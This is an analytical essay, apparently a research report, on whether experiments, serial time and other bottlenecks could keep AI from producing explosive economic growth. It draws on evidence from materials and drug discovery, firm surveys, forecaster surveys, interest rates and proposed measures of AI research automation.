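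The kind of data seems to matter more than the quantity. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests of predictions for unseen genes, the most accurate method was a linear model trained on data from genetic changes in a different type of cell. Data from millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes another linear model, which outperforms several neural networks on unseen cell types. It also cites a test of the reverse task, using a cell's response to identify which gene had been changed. Networks built to predict responses did little better than chance on that test. Biologists who need a dependable answer still have to change the gene and measure the effect.

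### Predicted materials and whether anyone made them

Scientists know the laws that govern a crystal, unlike those that govern a cell. Quantum mechanics determines a crystal's energy, and chemists have good approximations for calculating it. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds.

In 2023 DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed about 380,000 as the most stable. Its neural network learned from earlier energy calculations and proposed candidates for further calculation. Over several rounds, the share of its proposals that the calculations confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. This increase meant far fewer wasted calculations, but it does not measure any saving in laboratory work. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and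 Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make materials that calculations had predicted. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. They thought that in about two-thirds of cases the robots had probably made a known compound in which different metals were mixed at random, instead of the predicted compound, in which each metal had its own place in the crystal. The A-Lab team replied that it had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better.

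A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties, and its developers asked for one with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made the suggested compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen and measured 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a disordered compound first described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The stiffness calculation was fairly close, but whether the material was new depended on how its atoms were arranged, which the usual quick x-ray test can miss.

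Energy calculations also leave out much of what a chemist needs to know. Most describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero, while a furnace at 1,000 °C tends to mix the atoms. The calculations don't provide a recipe, and a stable crystal may be impossible to make if its ingredients form something else first.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

In drug development, calculation saves the most work before any patient is involved. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in a typical project, while conventional projects often need thousands. These figures don't show whether the chosen molecules do better in people.

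*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by staff of Boston Consulting Group and others, counted how many AI-discovered drugs passed each phase. The industry averages come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's figures for 2011–2020.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 80–90% | 52% |
| 2: first evidence of benefit | About 40% | 29% |
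| 3: large comparative trials | No record yet | 58% |

At these rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs would reach Phase 3, compared with 15 normally. A company would need to start trials of three drugs instead of seven to get one that far. Much of this gain comes from safety, and it would not make any single trial shorter.

The Phase 2 figure is very uncertain because, as BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes, the AI companies had completed only ten trials. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The 2024 analysis itself calls 40% comparable to the historical average. The Phase 1 rate covers only about two dozen molecules, and some of the early ones acted on well-studied proteins, which makes a safe result more likely.

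By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate is Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Computational design has not removed the risk of serious harm. IntuitionLabs also reports that the software company Schrödinger stopped developing one of its own drugs in August 2025 after the treatment contributed to two deaths.

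This pattern is consistent with the data available to train the models. Chemists have data on how millions of molecules dissolve, bind to proteins and poison cells, so AI can avoid many bad molecules. They have far less data on whether acting on a particular protein will cure a disease, and each new result takes years.

### When regulators accept a computer model

Even an accurate model replaces few required tests unless regulators accept its results. In 2008, for example, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of animal tests for the software that controls automatic insulin pumps. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, and its equations for how the body handles sugar draw on detailed measurements of about 200 people after a meal. Developers could quickly try a new program on all 300 virtual patients instead of spending months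 on animal tests, but they still had to test it in people before selling it.

Regulators also accept some calculations about how medicines interact. The company behind the cancer drug ibrutinib measured how much the drug's blood level rose when people also took a medicine that strongly blocks its breakdown. It then calculated the effect of weaker blockers, and the FDA let it put those results on the label without a separate trial of each. The calculated effects fell between cases that had already been measured, so a surprise was unlikely.

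Animal tests often predict effects in people poorly, so a computer model can be useful without being very accurate. Researchers at Oxford simulated the effect of 62 drugs on human heart cells and correctly judged the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm for 89% of them. Comparable tests on rabbits were right about 75% of the time. The simulation needed laboratory measurements of how each drug affects the heart's electrical channels, but these are quick and need no live animal.

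A law passed in December 2022 allows American drug companies to use alternatives to animal tests, including computer models, before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibody drugs. The alternatives include human tissue grown in a laboratory, so in some cases one experiment will replace another. The plan also leaves the long human trials in place.

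### Automated laboratories

Another remedy is to have robots run the experiments. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days while looking for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water. After each batch, a program chose the next mixtures based on the results so far. The best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones.

The robot raised throughput by working nearly around the clock, and the program improved the choice of experiments. *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a 2025 review by Adesiji and colleagues, estimates the benefit of better choices separately. In the typical published comparison, automated selection needed about a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as random choice or another simple plan. The gain varied widely and tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust.

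OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks applied the same idea to biology in 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The companies say this cut production costs by 40%. People could not easily have prepared that many mixtures by hand, but even with robots, each round had to wait for the previous one to finish.

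Robots can therefore save much more time in searches where people spend days mixing and measuring than in projects where they mostly wait for cells to grow.

### What the successful cases share

Calculation has replaced the most experiments where scientists knew the relevant laws or had many results to learn from, could check predictions cheaply, and stayed close to what they had already tested.

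| Prediction | Starting point | How people check it | Distance from past tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing at cruising speed | Known equations | Model in a wind tunnel | Small |
| Old warhead | Known physics and over 1,000 explosions | Experiments on its parts | Small |
| Protein shape | About 170,000 measured structures | Comparison with a new structure | Usually small |
| Cell's response to a new genetic change | Limited data, few known laws | Experiment on cells | Often large |
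| New crystal | Known laws, with approximations | Making and identifying it | Varies |
| New drug's benefit to patients | Few relevant results | Trials lasting years | Often large |

Calculation can be unreliable even when the laws are known, if it has to simplify them. The equations of airflow hold both at cruising speed and during landing, but the approximations used to solve them are less reliable during landing. A large dataset is also inadequate if it records the wrong thing, as the data from undisturbed cells did.

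When predictions can be checked cheaply against experiments, developers can find mistakes while there is still time to fix them. Since 1994, the CASP contest has asked researchers to predict protein structures that experimenters have just solved but not yet published. Nobody could fit a method to the unpublished answers, and each contest cost little because the measurements were going to happen anyway. AlphaFold 2 showed its accuracy there. Aircraft researchers have no comparable supply of new wings, and Coleman and colleagues note that the teams predicting maximum lift now work together on the same shape, so their results are not fully blind. The warhead programme is the exception. It cannot check the whole explosion, but it makes up for this with a large budget, detailed experiments on the parts, and designs that change very little.

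The need to stay close to past tests is the most serious limit for rapid growth, because the most valuable inventions are often the least like earlier ones. A developer can still reach a very different design in small steps, testing at each step to get new data for the next prediction. The National Ignition Facility took more than a decade to reach ignition this way. Better reasoning could allow larger steps or a more direct route.

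## What evidence would tell a bottleneck from fast growth

Karger and colleagues put average American growth between 2021 and 2025 at about 2.4% a year, with no sign yet of an acceleration. Bottlenecks could explain this, but so could weak AI, slow adoption or statistics that miss the gains. Of these, only a bottleneck would keep growth slow after AI had become capable and widely used.

The explanations differ in what they predict for the firms that use AI most. If AI is still weak, even these firms should gain little. If adoption is slow, they should pull far ahead of their rivals, and the average should rise as others copy them. If the statistics are wrong, they should be finishing more work even though their recorded sales per worker barely change. If there is a bottleneck, they should gain at first and then stop gaining even as AI improves, because something else limits them. To tell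 these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same firms through several generations of AI, because one year's figures aren't enough.

Measurement error can hide some of AI's benefit. GDP mostly records what people pay, so a free chatbot that saves someone an hour adds almost nothing to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study estimating that chatbots are worth far more to their users than AI companies earn from them. But an economy growing by 30% a year would need much more electricity, steel and freight, which people count in physical units, so errors in measuring GDP could not hide explosive growth for long.

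GDP figures are much less useful for detecting a modest acceleration, because American growth commonly varies by about two percentage points from year to year. A lasting rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would take about 16 years to stand out clearly from that variation, while growth of 30% would stand out in the first year.

### A test for each limit

More specific measures could give an answer sooner. The table lists one or two for each of the four limits, with the latest readings from earlier sections.

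| Limit | Prediction if the limit holds | Prediction if growth will be fast | Best available measure | Latest reading | What should change a reader's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's gains are not general | AI research speeds up while success at other work levels off | Success at other work keeps rising | Share of Remote Labor Index projects a client would accept | 15.8% in mid-2026, up from 2.5% in October 2025 | Against the limit: over 50% by the end of 2027, with similar gains in physical work. For it: a plateau below 30% |
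| Little headroom | Each gain in AI capability adds less to research | Each gain adds at least as much as the last | Rise in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly 9%, from staff's own estimates | Against: 15% or more in a randomised trial. For: a steady fall over several generations of models |
| Serial time | Development cycles stay as long however much companies spend | Cycles get shorter | Length of the largest training runs; time from first human trial to drug approval | Three months or more; 10.5 years for 2011–2020 | Against: several drugs for slow diseases approved within five years. For: no change by the mid-2030s despite much higher spending |
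| Reasoning cannot replace experiments | Each discovery takes as many experiments as before | Each takes fewer, even in unfamiliar problems | Molecules made per drug project; share of drugs passing Phase 2 | 60–200 instead of thousands; about 40%, from ten trials, against 29% normally | Against: 40% or more over 100 trials. For: about 29% over 100 trials |

The thresholds in the last column are judgement calls, but it is better to choose them before the results arrive. A hundred trials would be enough to test the last row. If 40 of 100 drugs passed, the true success rate would probably lie between 31% and 50%, so luck would be unlikely to explain the gap from the industry average. Someone would still have to check that the AI companies had not chosen easier diseases.

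Gains per point of capability can fall because a task has little room left for improvement or because research is short of people or chips. If adding more of both restores the gains, the task still has room for improvement.

Stable cycle times can also be misleading, because a company may use better algorithms to train a stronger model in the same three months instead of finishing sooner. Timing a fixed job, such as retraining last year's best model, would be a fairer test.

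A constant number of experiments per discovery doesn't rule out fast growth, since robots could run many more experiments at once. This number matters most where experiments are expensive or must be done in sequence, so researchers also need to know how long each cycle takes.

### Prices and income shares

When an input becomes a bottleneck, buyers compete for it and its price rises. But a higher price alone doesn't prove that the input limits growth. Suppose people and AI each do half of an economy's work, measured by cost, and AI's half grows tenfold while the human half stays the same. The task model gives these results for two elasticities of substitution:

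| | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.8 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| Pay for an hour of human work | 3.3 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Human work's share of income (initially 50%) | 91% | 24% |

Wages for nurses or electricians would rise in either case, so higher wages can't distinguish a bottleneck from fast growth. These workers' share of income is a better sign because it rises only when their work and the work AI can do are complements. It is still imperfect, because firms may give the cheaper input new tasks, as they did with computers.

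Spending shares can also reveal bottlenecks inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that if a company buys the mix of inputs that gives it the most research per dollar, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. For example, a company that spends a third of its research budget on staff would get about 0.33% more research from 1% more staff. If it got more than that, it could increase its research on the same budget by moving money from computing to hiring. If the share spent on experiments rose even as chips got cheaper, that would therefore suggest that experiments were becoming the bottleneck.

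How long a high price lasts also matters. Recent shortages of memory chips and electricity have raised prices, but new factories and power stations should ease those shortages. A shortage that persists through years of heavy investment is much better evidence of a bottleneck than a recent price rise.

Time spent on steps that must happen in sequence has no market price, because companies can't buy more of it. If this time is the bottleneck, the effect should appear in the prices of other things. For example, AI would make promising drug designs plentiful and cheap, while a drug that had already completed most of its trials would remain valuable.

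Early evidence from the labour market is hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while wages in those occupations rose. Firms may be keeping experienced people because AI cannot yet replace them. But a study of Denmark found a similar fall among young workers that was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

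### What interest rates should do

Investors have reason to think about growth decades ahead, and their expectations affect interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would therefore be high if markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. The usual equation is

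r = ρ + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their own consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 31% when they expect 30%.

The interest rate also depends on what borrowers can earn. If robots and factories could reproduce themselves in about a year, as Binder calculates, investors could borrow at very high interest to buy them and still profit. If scarce human labour limited output, extra machines would earn little and rates would stay low. So investors who expected AI to run into a lasting bottleneck would not bid rates up much.

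In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. That is strong evidence that investors did not regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a small chance. The next table uses the same values of ρ and θ, with growth at 2% for ten years and then either staying there or jumping to 30% for the next twenty.

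| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.4 percentage points to the bond's real rate. The bond's payment would be worth far more to its owner if growth stayed slow, because the owner would be much poorer than under explosive growth, so the slow-growth case largely determines what investors will pay for the bond today. The real rate on these bonds was slightly below zero in 2021. It has since risen by several times 0.4 percentage points, during a period of high inflation and tighter monetary policy.

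Another objection to the test is that interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. Someone who thinks they are wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before the bet pays off. Expected growth may also fail to raise rates if most people don't expect to share in it. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

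High interest rates would be ambiguous too. Governments and data-centre builders could push them up by borrowing heavily, even if output never accelerated. People who feared that AI would kill everyone would also have less reason to save, which could raise rates. The test is therefore better at showing that investors don't expect explosive growth soon than at showing that they do.

### What firms report

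The broadest evidence from ordinary firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%.

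The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers ask different questions. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American businesses used AI in December 2025, with 21% expected six months later. A 2025 McKinsey survey found that 88% of organisations used AI.

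Hours of use are more informative. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees in a companion survey used it for about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled what those employees produced during those 1.8 hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by about 4.5%. Slow adoption alone can therefore explain why productivity has not risen sharply.

The reported gain of 0.29% equals only about seven minutes of a 40-hour week. Either AI saves little time per hour of use, or most of the saved time does not lead to more sales. Executives may also have answered "no impact" when the gain was too small to notice.

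Large productivity gains on individual tasks could be producing only small gains for firms. Yotzov and colleagues cite studies in which AI made people much more productive at customer support and writing. Suppose an insurance office spends a tenth of its working time on letters, and AI lets the staff write them twice as fast. The office saves 5% of its time and can handle about 5% more claims if the staff use that time well. Even if the letters took no time at all, it could handle only 11% more. Similarly, AI has increased the amount of code programmers produce far more than the number of releases they finish.

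When AI produces large gains within tasks but small gains across firms, the bottleneck may still be temporary. The office may not yet have tried AI on the other 90% of its work. Its gains would level off near 11% if it only ever used AI for the letters, but they would keep growing if AI could also assess damage and negotiate settlements. Economists should therefore measure both how many tasks AI has taken over and how much it speeds up each one.

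The same executives expect larger effects soon, with AI raising productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information-technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The two measures of productivity differ, but the comparison suggests that American executives expect AI to have an effect similar to that of the 1990s boom.

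These executives have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly well a year ahead, but they have no such record for a new technology over three years. The survey also could not measure explosive growth, because the highest answer it offers is a gain of more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues count as 7.5%. The average could therefore never exceed 7.5%, even if every firm doubled its productivity.

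There are plans to repeat the survey twice a year, which will make it more useful. In Britain, the only country with an earlier round, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, and executives' own use rose by about half. If hours of use increase several times over and productivity still does not rise, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation.

### What forecasters expect

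Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), and members of the public to predict American economic growth. Respondents gave one forecast that took all possibilities into account and others that assumed a particular pace of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049.

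| Group | 2025–2029, all possibilities | 2045–2049, all possibilities | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The forecasts that cover all scenarios are more optimistic than they look, since two official long-run forecasts put growth in the late 2040s at only 1.3% and 1.6%, partly because the population is ageing. But none of the median forecasts is close to 30%, even with rapid AI progress. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and superforecasters gave it about 13%.

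The rapid scenario's forecasts are the most relevant to bottlenecks because they assume capable AI. The scenario leaves adoption open, and respondents had to allow for regulation and other delays. If growth is only 3.5% almost twenty years after AI surpassed people at most work, bottlenecks or barriers to adoption must have blocked nearly all of AI's potential effect on growth. The typical economist gave a 90% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be below 7%. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, consider explosive growth about as likely as not once AI can do most or all human tasks.

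Growth could be much faster than the median forecast. AI experts' range for the late 2040s extended to 9.3%, and some forecast growth well above 10%. Many respondents based their forecasts on past growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies. That is sensible if AI resembles those technologies, but less useful for predicting the effects of machines that can do most physical and cognitive work. The survey ended in February 2026, so the forecasts do not reflect models released later that year.

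Estimates from economic models differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and another model in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. The first is based on the tasks AI can profitably take over soon, while the second assumes AI that can do almost any job. Much of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about what AI can do.

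### What AI companies could publish

AI companies have the data to check several of the limits within their own research. Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. Outsiders know little about how much computing went into models trained since 2024, so they can't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs.

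The division of spending matters because research effort is a weighted average. Its growth rate is

g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

where S is each input's share of spending and g is its growth rate. L stands for human researchers, E for experimental compute, and K for the computing that runs AI researchers. Suppose human research and experiments both triple in a year while the use of AI researchers grows a hundredfold. If AI researchers account for 1% of spending, total effort grows 3.1-fold. If they account for 20%, it grows sixfold.

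In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, if algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, self-sustaining acceleration would require each point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 16% in the first case and 25% in the second. No company has published the share, although companies' accountants could probably calculate it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Several could help to locate a bottleneck:

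- **Computing as a share of research spending.** This share should rise as AI replaces people. Companies already have the accounts, but larger training runs or dearer chips would also raise it.
- **How companies use their computing.** If internal AI researchers use a growing share compared with outside customers, automation is probably increasing. Companies consider this information very sensitive because it reveals their strategy to competitors.
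- **How researchers spend their time.** Software could record whether they are writing code, monitoring experiments or reviewing AI's work. Adding a category for waiting would give a fairly direct measure of serial time.
- **The number of researchers.** A fall might indicate automation, but companies may hire more people while a few human tasks still limit progress.

The share of research that is automated may be a poor guide to how fast it runs. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate most of its research and still have to wait for people to do one remaining task, such as setting the overall direction. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the original work instantly, research can run at most 20 times as fast. At 99% the limit is 100 times, so a rise of four percentage points raises the limit fivefold.

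Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, so outsiders would need a way to check the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments consider requiring standard reports on these bottlenecks. Companies could share the sensitive figures with officials or auditors in confidence.

For the wider economy, Cunningham and colleagues want records that link the tasks firms give to AI with the firms' output, and that track both as AI improves. Economists could then see whether a firm's gains stopped because its AI had stopped taking over tasks or because something else was holding the firm back.

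### Varying labour and computing at random

Spending records have not settled whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, because companies decide how much to spend on each at the same time. A company might hire more people and buy more chips in the same year because it expects a breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then measuring how much progress each team makes. Random assignment would ensure that better teams did not systematically get more of either.

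The size of the change matters a lot. The table shows how much faster a team should progress when it gets more labour but the same amount of computing. It uses the standard task equation and assumes that labour and computing start with equal shares of the cost and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with twice the labour | Progress with ten times the labour |
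|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

Doubling labour would show whether extra labour is almost useless without more computing, but would barely distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from one of 2. A tenfold increase would distinguish them clearly. Few companies would give a randomly chosen team ten times as many human researchers, but they could much more easily give it ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a cheaper version of the experiment.

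If ten times as many AI agents made little extra progress, they might lack computing for experiments, or they might all be stuck on the same ideas. Giving some of the teams ten times the computing as well would help to separate these explanations. If those teams then progressed much faster, computing was the bottleneck, and otherwise it was probably the agents themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be quick to collect, but the table shows that managers would need to know whether doubling the staff would speed up progress by 33% or 46%, and nobody could expect a guess to be that precise. Asking about ten times the staff would help, though few managers have experienced such a change.

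The experiment should also use models of several sizes, to show whether researchers need larger experiments as their models grow. Whitfill and Wu assumed this in only one of their two estimates of the elasticity.
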